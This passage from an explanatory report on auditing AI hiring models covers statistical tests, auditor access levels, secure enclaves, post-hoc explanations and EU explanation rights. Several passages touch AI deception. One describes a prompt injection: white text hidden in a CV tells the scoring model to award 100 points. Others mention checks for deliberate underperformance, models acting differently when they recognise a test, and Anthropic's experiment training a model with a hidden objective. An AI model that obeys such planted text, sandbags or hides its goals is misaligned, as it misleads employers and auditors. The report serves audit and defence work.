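Here p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of men and women, and p is the pass rate for everyone together, 136/400 or 0.34. The standard error is √(0.34 × 0.66 × 0.01), or about 0.0474, so z is 0.12/0.0474, or about 2.5. If the model's true pass rates for men and women were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large only about 1% of the time. By convention, a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as significant, because chance alone produces a value that far from zero only 5% of the time.

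| Applicants of each sex | Men passed | Women passed | Ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 56 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 250 | 0.83 | 2.5 |

With 50 applicants of each sex and the same pass rates, the ratio is still 0.70, but z falls to about 1.3. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The four-fifths rule would flag both samples, while a significance test would flag only the larger one. In the last row, which repeats the earlier example of the four-fifths rule, the ratio is above 0.8, but the gap is as hard to explain by chance as the one in the first row. The auditor needs both figures, because the ratio measures how large the gap is and z measures how strong the evidence is that the gap isn't due to chance.

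The calculation assumes that the applicants are independent random draws from the people the model will score. This assumption fails if the company gives the auditor only the quarter with the most favorable results, or if many people apply several times. Applicants who don't state their sex can also distort the result, because New York's rules exclude them from the comparison and don't allow the auditor to infer the missing answers. A high z doesn't prove that the model treats equally qualified people differently, since the men and women who applied may have had different qualifications.

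Cen and Alur's most useful point is that the auditor's starting presumption determines who has to prove what. A significance test keeps its starting presumption unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it. If the auditor presumes that the model is fair, a company with a biased model benefits from releasing as little data as possible, because the auditor can't reject that presumption with data on only 50 applicants. A company with a fair model also can't meet New York's requirement under this presumption, because a test can never produce a significant result in favour of the presumption it starts from.

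The auditor can instead presume that the model is unfair and make the vendor prove otherwise. Suppose the vendor has to show, with the usual 95% confidence, that the gap is smaller than five percentage points. Even if exactly 34% of each group passed, the vendor would need data on about 490 applicants of each sex, which gives it a reason to hand over more data. This seems better when the vendor controls the records, though it would be hard on a small employer that has only ever had 80 applicants.

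With black-box access, an auditor who has too few real applications can submit thousands of invented ones. Invented applicants may not resemble real ones, so the results show how the model treats the test cases, not what happened to the people who applied. New York's rules allow test data only when there aren't enough real results. Running many tests also makes false alarms more likely. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons of a perfectly fair model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

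### What 3,000 clean tests show

Queries are much weaker evidence that something never happens. Suppose the vendor says that its model never scores a file it couldn't read, and an auditor submits 3,000 applications without seeing it happen. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 3,000 clean results is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model fails at most about 0.1% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of tests quickly gives the same answer.

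If the vendor's customers put ten million applications through the model, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures. The test results are consistent with both that number and zero. To lower the upper limit on the failure rate to one in ten million, the auditor would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

Even the 0.1% figure holds only if the auditor draws the applications at random from the kind the model will really receive, including badly scanned ones, and recognises failures when they happen. The results must also be independent of one another, and the model must behave the same way after the test as during it. Casper and colleagues point out more generally that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

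The figure is almost no help in estimating the risk from people who go looking for a failure. An applicant could hide white text in a CV that tells the model to award 100 points. If one wording in a million works, 3,000 random tests will almost certainly miss it. Once somebody posts that wording online, thousands of applicants can use it within a week. A search with gradients is more likely than random testing to find the wording before applicants do. If the search finds nothing, the vendor has better evidence that the model is safe from this trick than random tests could give, though still not proof.

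### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the leading AI developers. The level indicates how much confidence readers should place in an audit's conclusions, so it depends on the auditor's time and methods as well as access.

| Level | Duration | Access | Main methods | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), its raw scores for possible next words, and the option to switch off safety filters; a few internal documents | The auditor's own private tests; some attempts to provoke harmful behaviour; interviews with key staff | Possible already |
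| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training data and logs; records of decisions and incidents | Repeating some of the company's tests; checking for deliberate underperformance; confirming that the audited model is the one in use | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to every model; the right to examine any system or decision | Continuous monitoring; study of the models' internals; review of major decisions as the company makes them | Perhaps early 2027 |
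| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams, including tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Checks on the computing hardware, including taking samples apart; rewards for whistleblowers | Perhaps late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. They can find obvious faults, but not a model the company has hidden from them. AAL-2 should reveal carelessness or test results selected to look good, though it still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor. AAL-3 should catch most concealment. Only AAL-4 is meant for a company that would cheat whenever it could, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments might need it to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

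The higher levels cover the whole company because an accurate audit of one model can miss risks from the company's other models. A developer may have a well-protected public product and a less protected internal version with wider permissions. The hiring vendor could likewise submit its standard model for audit and leave out a version it had retrained for its largest customer.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for leading models in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Spending this much would be excessive for most hiring tools, because a few thousand test applications and a day with the vendor's records would answer most of a customer's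 questions.

### Access under the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commits the developers that sign it to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but it doesn't specify what that means in practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels and matches each to one of three standards that the Code names as ways to be "appropriate".

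- **AL1 ("best practice").** Evaluators get black-box access, including to versions from different stages of training and a version without refusal training. They also see the chain of thought, can switch off the filters, and receive basic information about the training data and protections.
- **AL2 ("the state of the art").** Evaluators can also retrain the model on their own data, see the probabilities of its words, and read a detailed description of how the developer ran its own tests.
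- **AL3 ("more innovative").** Evaluators get white-box access, a detailed breakdown of the training data, and the developer's full internal test reports.

The matching is Charnock and colleagues' own interpretation, and they warn that meeting "best practice" may not be enough to comply with the Code. The Code is more specific about time and describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Developers have often allowed much less, and Anthropic gave the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 no more than a week.

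Deeper access can partly make up for a lack of time, because an evaluator who can see word probabilities needs fewer queries to get a reliable estimate. But one kind of access can't always replace another. A backdoor can stay hidden from an auditor with only black-box access to the model, even one who has read the entire training dataset. A developer may also give an auditor too little information to check a claim. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results, which was useful to know, but METR couldn't verify it.

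The two scales measure different things. Charnock and colleagues describe what an evaluator needs in order to test one model for dangerous capabilities, while Brundage and colleagues describe how far to trust conclusions about a company. An evaluator with AL2 access for 20 business days would have roughly the model access that AAL-2 requires, but far less time than the months of work it calls for. Nothing on the AL scale corresponds to AAL-4, because even AL3 doesn't require any effort to catch a deceptive developer. An embedded assessment such as METR's investigation inside OpenAI, which was brief but drew on internal records, doesn't fit neatly on either scale.

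The scales also differ on where black-box access ends. AAL-1 is labelled black-box but includes the raw scores for possible next words, which Charnock and colleagues count as grey-box. Casper helped write both papers, so the discrepancy probably reflects unsettled vocabulary. Because a label such as "black-box" or "level 2" could mislead, an audit report should list what the auditor could do and see, as Casper and colleagues also recommend.

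### What deeper access could leak

Developers' main reason for refusing deeper access is security. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, mapped the dangers for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, after consulting 39 experts. They identify seven:

- theft of the model;
- reconstruction, in which someone learns enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model;
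- manipulation of the model itself;
- ways round its safety controls;
- accidental exposure;
- stolen passwords or other credentials;
- access that stays open after the evaluation ends.

They then rate how much each type of access contributes to each danger. The riskiest is write access, which lets an evaluator change the model, for instance by retraining it or removing its safety controls. Read-only access to a model's internals gets a high rating for theft and accidental exposure. Every type of access carries some risk. Someone who can only query the model can still train an imitation on its answers and look for wordings that get past its safety controls.

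The ratings rest largely on expert judgement, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Google supported the project, though the report argues against blanket restrictions on access. A more serious limitation is that the ratings don't subtract the risk that already exists. Anyone can pay to query a released model, so giving an auditor the same access adds very little danger. Access to an unreleased model with its filters switched off adds more. Write access is also much safer if the auditor works on an isolated copy, because no change can reach customers.

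In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including the weights, soon leaked on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. But an auditor can examine a model without taking a copy. Casper and colleagues argue that, with the right safeguards, auditors needn't pose much more risk than current practices do, and that employees may pose more risk than auditors because competitors regularly try to hire them.

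The least expensive safeguards are ordinary security measures. Hurel and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, hardware security keys, logs of each session, and a checklist for closing access when the audit ends. A hiring vendor could adopt them all in a week.

### Ways to give access without leaks

| Method | What it proves | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| On-site room | Nothing by itself; each side trusts the other's staff, backed by contracts and logs | Travel and supervision; the developer may be able to watch the tests |
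| Restricted interface | Nothing by itself about which model answered | Building and securing the interface; analyses it doesn't allow |
| Secure enclave | Only the code both sides approved ran on the model and the test data | Special hardware and preparation; trust in the hardware's maker |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A stated result came from a particular model and calculation, without revealing the model | Heavy computing; little use for open-ended exploration |

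In **on-site rooms**, auditors work at the developer's premises, on its machines, with as much access as they need. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. It is the most flexible method, because an auditor who notices something odd can follow it up at once. It also suits documents and interviews, which no interface can replace. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, where a "clean team" reads the other firm's secrets but stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

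With a restricted interface, the weights stay on the developer's servers and the auditor sends instructions remotely. If the interface allows any analysis but no copying, Casper and colleagues call the result de facto white-box access. In one version, the auditor writes tests using a mock model and mock data, then submits them to run on the real ones. Deciding what the interface may return is difficult because some combinations of weights and internal values would let an auditor reconstruct part of the model. Charnock and colleagues note that word probabilities alone can reveal details such as the model's size. Restricting the output tightly prevents this but may also block the test the auditor most needs.

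Both methods protect the developer better than the auditor. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that the version with mock models requires the developer to read and approve all of the auditor's code. A developer that has seen the tests can train its next model to pass them, and then the auditor has to write new ones. The vendor of a hiring model, for example, could learn which pairs of applications the auditor compares and adjust only the scores of those applications.

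A **secure enclave** is a protected part of a computer that encrypts data even while working on it, so neither the developer nor the auditor can read what the other has put in. It can also produce a certificate showing which program it ran. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic supplied a model and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) supplied sensitive questions about biology. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, ran both inside an enclave. The certificates showed that the enclave had run only the evaluation code that Anthropic and the institute had approved. The evaluation took less than two hours, not counting preparation. Brundage and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, such trials had used only small systems that weren't in commercial use.

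*Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a November 2026 pilot in which researchers from Google, OpenMined and other organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial Google model, on prompts from a private benchmark called AILuminate. It reports that Google never saw the prompts and the evaluators never saw the weights. The enclave ran on Google's own cloud, so the prompts' secrecy depended on the hardware keeping Google out. Enclaves are designed to do this, but an auditor who suspected Google of cheating might prefer a data centre that Google doesn't operate.

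Enclaves have other limits. Developers run their largest models across many chips, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that trusted output from one chip may not give auditors enough information. Encryption can also slow the chips. A certificate about the evaluation code doesn't show that customers use the model that was tested, so the auditor still has to compare hashes, as described earlier. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes special hardware that would confirm which model the auditor had tested and reveal only the final result. This protects both sides best, but an auditor who receives only a final score can't read the strange answers that often prompt an investigation.

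**Zero-knowledge proofs**, the mathematical proofs mentioned earlier, tie an answer to a particular model while keeping the model secret. An auditor who relies on one doesn't have to trust the vendor's hardware or staff. But the vendor normally has to run the test itself to produce the proof, so it sees the auditor's questions. The amount of computing required is a larger obstacle. Charnock and colleagues say that privacy tools of this kind must become more efficient before developers can rely on them for large models. A valid proof also doesn't show whether the test was any good.

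For the hiring model, simple methods would provide most of the access the auditor needs. The vendor could give the auditor a test account with a high query limit, and a room to read the training records and question the engineers. An enclave would be worth setting up only if the auditor wanted to use the same secret test applications on many vendors, because if one vendor saw them, the auditor might no longer be able to compare the vendors fairly.

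## How explanations of decisions help or mislead an auditor

A vendor that refuses to give an auditor access to its model may still offer to explain the model's decisions. It can tell each rejected applicant which facts counted against them without revealing the weights or the training data. Researchers disagree about how much such explanations help an audit. Some treat explainability as close to a precondition. Verma and colleagues, for example, list the lack of it among the significant barriers to auditing AI, even though their definition of auditability doesn't require it. Others think an auditor who can test a system should do that and ignore the explanations. Still others treat explanations as potentially useful evidence that somebody has to check.

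ProPublica investigated COMPAS without ever learning its formula, which suggests that an audit doesn't need an explainable system. Explanations matter more when someone wants to know why something happened, as Anna Weber does.

### What each kind of explanation tells an auditor

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the hiring model uses only two facts about each applicant:

score = 46 + 5 × (years of experience) − 8 (if the applicant has a career gap)

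Anna Weber has four years of experience and a career gap, so she scores 58 and misses the cut-off of 60.

A **feature attribution** divides responsibility for a decision among the inputs. Two popular tools for this are LIME and SHAP. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, describe how LIME works:

1. It makes many slightly altered copies of the application.
2. It gets the model's decision on each copy.
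3. It gives more weight to the copies that closely resemble the original.
4. It fits a simple weighted sum to those decisions and reports the inputs with the largest weights.

SHAP instead compares the application with a reference group and divides the difference in scores among the inputs. The choice of group can change the answer, as it does for Anna Weber:

| Reference group | Average experience | Share with a career gap | Points due to experience | Points due to the gap |
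|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 4 years | 10% | 0 | −7.2 |
| People the company hired | 7 years | 5% | −15 | −7.6 |

Both rows are correct. Her career gap accounts for her entire shortfall when she is compared with all applicants, but her lack of experience seems to matter twice as much as the gap when she is compared with the people the company hired. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example, in which changing the reference group moves almost all of the responsibility from one input to another. An auditor can still use an attribution as a lead. A large figure for career gaps is a good reason to submit pairs of applications that differ only in the gap.

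A **counterfactual explanation** states the smallest change to an input that would have changed the decision. For example, five more months of experience would have raised Anna Weber's score to just past 60. An auditor can easily check this by submitting the changed application. But she would also have passed 60 without the career gap, scoring 66. Both explanations are true, and which change is smaller depends on how one compares months with gaps. The company can send her whichever explanation is less likely to end in a complaint. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in the German Credit dataset, a standard set of bank customers' records with 20 facts about each person.

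An **inherently interpretable model** is simple enough for people to read directly, like the formula above. An auditor who has the formula can recalculate the score of 58 and see that a career gap lowers it by eight points, without relying on a separate explanation that might be wrong. Bordt and colleagues expected such models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research testing this between parties with opposing interests. A vendor may also refuse to use one because rivals could easily copy it or because it predicts less well. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a 2026 paper on building readable models at a much larger scale, accepts that after-the-fact methods such as LIME can succeed. It argues that their success isn't guaranteed, because ordinary training rewards a model only for predicting well and not for being easy to explain.

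### How a truthful explanation saves queries

In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) worked out how much explanations can help an auditor who has only black-box access. Their auditor wants to know whether a model is sensitive to a feature, meaning that changing that feature alone sometimes changes the decision. Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of applications that differ only in that feature. If 1% of such pairs get different decisions, the auditor needs about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of finding at least one that does.

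For a linear model, one truthful counterfactual is enough. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and an offset, and approves the application if the total is above zero. In symbols, it approves when w · x + b > 0, where x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights and b the offset. The boundary between approval and rejection is flat, and the shortest route from any point to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle. The weight vector w also points at a right angle to the boundary, so the nearest boundary point x′ must lie along it:

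x′ = x + t w

Because x′ is on the boundary, w · x′ + b = 0. Substituting the first equation into this one gives:

t = −(w · x + b) / ‖w‖²

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Suppose the weights are (3, 4), the offset is −10 and the rejected application is (0, 0). Then t = 10/25 = 0.4, and the boundary point is (1.2, 1.6). This point is on the boundary because 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10, which cancels the offset. The counterfactual lies just beyond it.

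The two inputs change by 1.2 and 1.6, the same 3-to-4 ratio as their weights. If the second input is the applicant's sex, the auditor now knows that sex affects the decision, because the counterfactual would have left it unchanged if its weight were zero. The same reasoning works for a model with 500 inputs.

This result can easily fail in practice. It depends on allowing counterfactuals that no real person could match, such as a value of 1.6 for sex. A tool built to advise applicants would probably never suggest changing their sex, so the auditor couldn't learn from its answers whether sex mattered. The result also depends on using straight-line distance. If the tool instead minimizes the total change across inputs, it raises only the second input, to 2.5. The first input stays at 0 even though its weight is 3, so the auditor could wrongly conclude that it doesn't affect the decision. The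 auditor therefore has to agree on the measure of distance before requesting counterfactuals.

Other explanations save the auditor less. An anchor describes a range of inputs within which almost every application gets the same decision, such as "applicants with a career gap and less than four years of experience fail". For a decision tree, a model built from a series of yes-or-no questions, a decision path lists the questions that led to the decision.

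| Explanation | Model | Queries needed in the worst case | Results in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual | Linear | One | None reported |
| Anchor | Linear | About as many as it takes to learn the model without explanations | Less than half as many as without anchors, on income data |
| Decision path | Decision tree | Grows in proportion to the size of the tree | An average of 10 for a tree with 1,158 nodes and 54 for one with 1,030 |

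In the worst case, an anchor gives a range that is accurate but covers only applications whose results the auditor could already have predicted. Typical anchors cover more. Decision paths also did much better than their worst case. Random testing took an average of 160 queries on the first of the two trees in the table and 905 on the second. But every tree in the experiments used the feature in question, so the auditor could stop on finding it. Confirming that a tree never used the feature might require exploring every branch, so models that don't use it take the most queries to audit.

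### The bouncer problem

These savings depend on the company telling the truth. If it answers every query using a model other than its real one, the auditor can't detect this from the answers, according to *XAudit* by Yadav and colleagues. The paper suggests that the company give the real model to a trusted third party, which would answer the queries instead.

If the decisions are real and only the explanations are false, the auditor can check the explanations against the decisions. Suppose the company claims that (0, 2.5) is the nearest approved point in straight-line distance to the application in the earlier example. The auditor can try closer points and might find that the model approves (1.3, 1.7), which is only about 2.1 away. That would disprove the claim. This search becomes much harder with many inputs. Checking anchors can take more queries than testing the feature directly, so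 Yadav and colleagues recommend doing without anchors when the company is likely to lie.

Anna Weber can't do any of this, because she has one decision and one explanation. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares someone in her position to a person turned away from a nightclub. A bouncer who rejects people for the color of their skin won't admit it. Instead, he tells a person wearing white shoes that the club doesn't allow white shoes. That reason applies to the person and fits the decision, so they can't tell this bouncer from one who really enforces a rule about shoes.

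Le Merrer and Trédan prove that any single explanation from a remote system can hide the real reason for a decision. A company can decide on a forbidden ground, then find a lawful rule that would have given the same person the same result and present that rule as the explanation. Such rules are easy to find because, when only two decisions are possible, half of all conceivable lawful rules agree with the real decision about any one person.

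People can expose the lie by comparing the decisions and explanations they received. If the club turns one person away for wearing white shoes but lets in another who wears them, the shoes were not the real reason. Le Merrer and Trédan look for "incoherent pairs", meaning two people who are the same in every lawful respect but get different decisions. One such pair proves that the system uses something it shouldn't. Every system that uses a forbidden feature has at least one such pair, but finding it could mean searching all possible inputs.

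To see how long the search might take, they trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit data, then swapped four sensitive facts between real profiles: employment, age, whether the person was a foreigner, and combined sex and marital status. Swapping all four changed 4.25% of the decisions, while swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27%. By the paper's calculation, a tester would need 160 pairs for 99% confidence in the first case and 2,555 in the second. A simpler calculation that treats the pairs as independent gives about 110 and 1,700.

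Le Merrer and Trédan consider these numbers discouraging, and they are for an individual applicant. A company could also block anyone who sent that many queries. But an auditor with a test account could submit 2,555 pairs in an afternoon. The networks also relied only slightly on the sensitive facts, and a model that discriminated more heavily would be easier to catch.

Several research teams have shown that whoever controls an explanation tool can make it hide bias. Bordt and colleagues therefore distinguish cooperative contexts, in which everyone wants the explanation to be accurate, from adversarial ones. A vendor's engineers who use LIME to find out why their model marks down good candidates have a reason to choose the most revealing settings. The vendor has much less reason to do so when it explains a decision to an applicant who might sue.

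### Why honest explanations disagree

Even a company that wants to be truthful has to choose among explanation methods that give different answers. Bordt and colleagues used four methods to explain the same model's prediction about the same person, and the methods gave different results for which facts had mattered most. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which methods widely treated as interchangeable ranked the inputs quite differently. The median rank correlation was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

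The same paper warns that two methods may disagree because they measure different things, as with the two reference groups for Anna Weber. A disagreement reveals instability only if both methods explain the same output, use the same reference point and alter the inputs in the same way. This caution is sensible for researchers, but it doesn't help the applicant, who sees one list of reasons and doesn't know what the method behind it measures.

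Explanation methods can also disagree when inputs are correlated. Suppose older applicants usually have more experience. To measure the effect of age, one method might change an applicant's age but not their experience, which creates improbable people such as a 22-year-old with 20 years of experience. Another might change experience to match, and so attribute to age some of the effect of experience. *GRANITE* (2026) shows that these two approaches can disagree even about an input that enters the model as a simple weighted term. It tries to identify groups of cases in which the methods agree, where an auditor could reasonably trust the explanations more.

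Explanations also depend on the choice of model. Bordt and colleagues trained two kinds of model on the same medical data. The models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their explanations could differ considerably even for patients about whom they agreed. In a similar experiment on the German Credit dataset, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for the other. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) proposes a score for how consistent an explanation stays across models that make the same predictions. If the hiring vendor had chosen another equally accurate model, Anna Weber might have received the same rejection with different reasons.

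For these reasons, an auditor shouldn't treat a single attribution as a finding. A report that relies on attributions should identify the method, its settings and the reference group, and state whether another reasonable choice gave the same result.

### Can anyone check the explanations?

If companies must explain their decisions, somebody needs to be able to tell whether the explanations are made up. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) asked how much data this takes for someone with no access to the model. Their auditor, who could be a group of applicants, collects many people's decisions and explanations. The auditor treats each explanation as a simple rule and checks whether that rule holds for everyone similar to the person who received it.

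Finding similar people is difficult. Suppose the rule given to Anna Weber applies to one applicant in 10,000. Among 2,000 applicants, it probably covers nobody else, so no other applicant's result can contradict it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the amount of data the auditor needs is roughly inversely proportional to the share of people each explanation covers. If that share falls by a factor of 100, the auditor needs about 100 times as much data.

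The share can be extremely small when a model uses many inputs. In one mathematical example, the data lies on three nested spheres and the explanations are linear. Some explanations must either be wrong for at least a sixth of the cases they cover, or cover at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that is less than one case in a billion. The example is artificial, and the authors accept that auditors can check some explanations of simple tables with few columns. Auditors might be able to check some explanations of a hiring model that takes a dozen fields from a form, but almost certainly not those of a model that reads whole CVs.

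Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can't verify explanations in complex settings and that a third party with more access has to do it. Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations are useless even to an examiner who can verify them, because checking whether explanations match the model requires being able to query it, and an examiner who can query the model should test its decisions directly.

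Explanations seem useless for measuring whether a hiring model treats groups equally, because a paired test measures this more directly and the vendor has no hand in it. They can help with other questions. In *XAudit*, truthful explanations sharply reduced the number of queries. Who produces the explanation matters most. An auditor with query access can run LIME on the hiring model with settings the vendor didn't choose, then test whatever it turns up. This won't reveal the one true reason for a decision, because, as Bordt and colleagues point out, a complicated model usually has no such reason.

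Cryptography can solve part of the problem for people without access. In Yadav and colleagues' ExpProof system, the company commits to one model in advance and uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that it calculated each explanation from that model with the agreed method. The company and the customer each supply part of the random number that determines which altered copies LIME tries, so the company can't pick convenient ones. On small neural networks, each proof took at most 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check.

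This would stop a company from explaining a model other than the one it used. It wouldn't make LIME's explanations more meaningful. An agreed method with a badly chosen setting would produce certified but misleading explanations, so someone independent would still have to choose the method.

### A person's right to an explanation

European law gives people some rights to an explanation whether or not anyone audits the system. They come from two laws, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act:

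| Provision | Decisions it covers | What the person can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | A human to step in, a chance to give their view, and a way to contest the decision |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | At least the same decisions | Meaningful information about the logic involved and the consequences |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions that an organisation bases on the output of most listed high-risk systems, if they seriously affect the person | A clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

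Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. The GDPR's introductory text gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under an earlier judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA, producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 could therefore still apply if the company that rejected Anna Weber replied that the vendor only supplied a score.

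The European Commission has proposed weakening the prohibition in Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a ban with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among EU governments in early 2026 appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

The most important ruling on what a company has to explain is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the EU's Court of Justice issued in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet gave her little more than a score, which indicated that her credit was very good, and a statement that it had weighted certain facts about her equally. The Austrian court handling her case saw clear signs that this information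 was false.

The Court of Justice held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form she can understand. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

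Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets excused it from saying more, and Austrian law generally denied access in such cases. The Court rejected a blanket exclusion. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

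This arrangement is one way around the bouncer problem. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had said that the woman would need a list of scores to check the explanation, all calculated by the company using the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The ruling doesn't entitle her to such a list, but an authority or court could examine it for her. It would have to look for contradictions between cases as well as decide whether the company's secret deserves protection.

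The EU AI Act's *Article 86* is broader in one respect, because it doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. If a recruiter had genuinely considered Anna Weber's score and then rejected her, she might have no claim under Article 22 but could still use Article 86. She would ask the company that rejected her for an explanation. That company may know little about how the vendor's model works, so its contract should require the vendor to help.

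It is less clear when she could first use this right. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the amendment delaying the duties for high-risk systems left the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 unchanged. The Commission's original proposal for that amendment, reproduced in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), applied the delay to three sections of the Act. Article 86 is not in any of them, but one contains the rules on which systems count as high-risk. An employer could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until those rules start in December 2027.

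These rights fall short of an audit because they serve someone who wants to understand or contest one decision. The law therefore favors a short, readable answer. An auditor would usually learn more from the formula that the Court considered too complex to count as an explanation.

### Fair explanations and unfair results

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the company with the simplified model, and all have four years of experience. One in ten of the men and four in ten of the women have a career gap, often because they were caring for children. The model rejects everyone with a gap, so it rejects 100 men and 400 women. The pass rate is 60% for women and 90% for men. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.67, well below the four-fifths threshold.

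Each of the 500 rejected applicants receives a letter stating that five more months of experience would have changed the result. Every letter is true, and a man and a woman with the same history get the same one. An auditor could read all 500 letters without finding a fault in any of them, but would see immediately from a count of how many went to women that women were rejected disproportionately often.

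The one-query test from *XAudit* would also miss it. Sex has no weight in this model, so a truthful counterfactual would show that the model isn't sensitive to it. The career gap acts as a proxy, a permitted input that partly stands in for a protected one. In another example from *XAudit*, a home postcode stands in for race in loan decisions. The auditor would have to know which inputs might be proxies and test each one.

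*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) proposes explanations designed to reveal proxies. The method needs background knowledge about how inputs relate to protected groups, and a measure of "aptitude", which covers whatever is relevant to the task and doesn't depend on group membership. It matches people of equal aptitude across groups and identifies which inputs act as unjustified proxies in a decision. The paper demonstrates the method on examples from the German Credit dataset.

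Deciding what counts as aptitude is the hard part. The vendor might say that a career gap is relevant to the job because people who have been away from work need more training. A rejected applicant might answer that the effect disappears within weeks. Evidence about how people with career gaps perform once hired could settle that disagreement, but no explanation method can. Explanations become useful again after an auditor has found the difference in pass rates. An attribution might identify the career gap as the cause, and the auditor could confirm it by removing the eight-point deduction and rescoring everyone. In this example, all 2,000 applicants would then pass.

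## Looking inside a language model during an audit

The hiring model does one job, so an auditor can learn a lot by sending it applications and reading the scores. Suppose the company replaces it with an assistant built on a general-purpose language model, which recruiters use to summarise CVs, draft letters and answer questions about employment law. The same kind of test gives much weaker evidence about the assistant, because people can type anything into it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts 100 fragments long. People also use the same model for very different tasks. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of teachers planning lessons and programmers writing software, and warn that audits of overall performance have to handle such differences carefully.

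Paired applications work because the auditor already knows which fact to vary. An auditor who doesn't know that the assistant writes colder summaries of CVs from one university may never compare them with summaries of other CVs. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, as Anthropic cautions about its own audits. Some auditors have therefore started examining what happens inside the model between the input and the output.

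### The hidden-objective experiment

In March 2025 Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, the best-known test of whether looking inside a language model helps an audit. One group of researchers trained a model to pursue a secret objective, and four other teams tried to find out what it was. In this kind of test, called an auditing game, the group that trained the model knows the right answer, which nobody does in a real audit.

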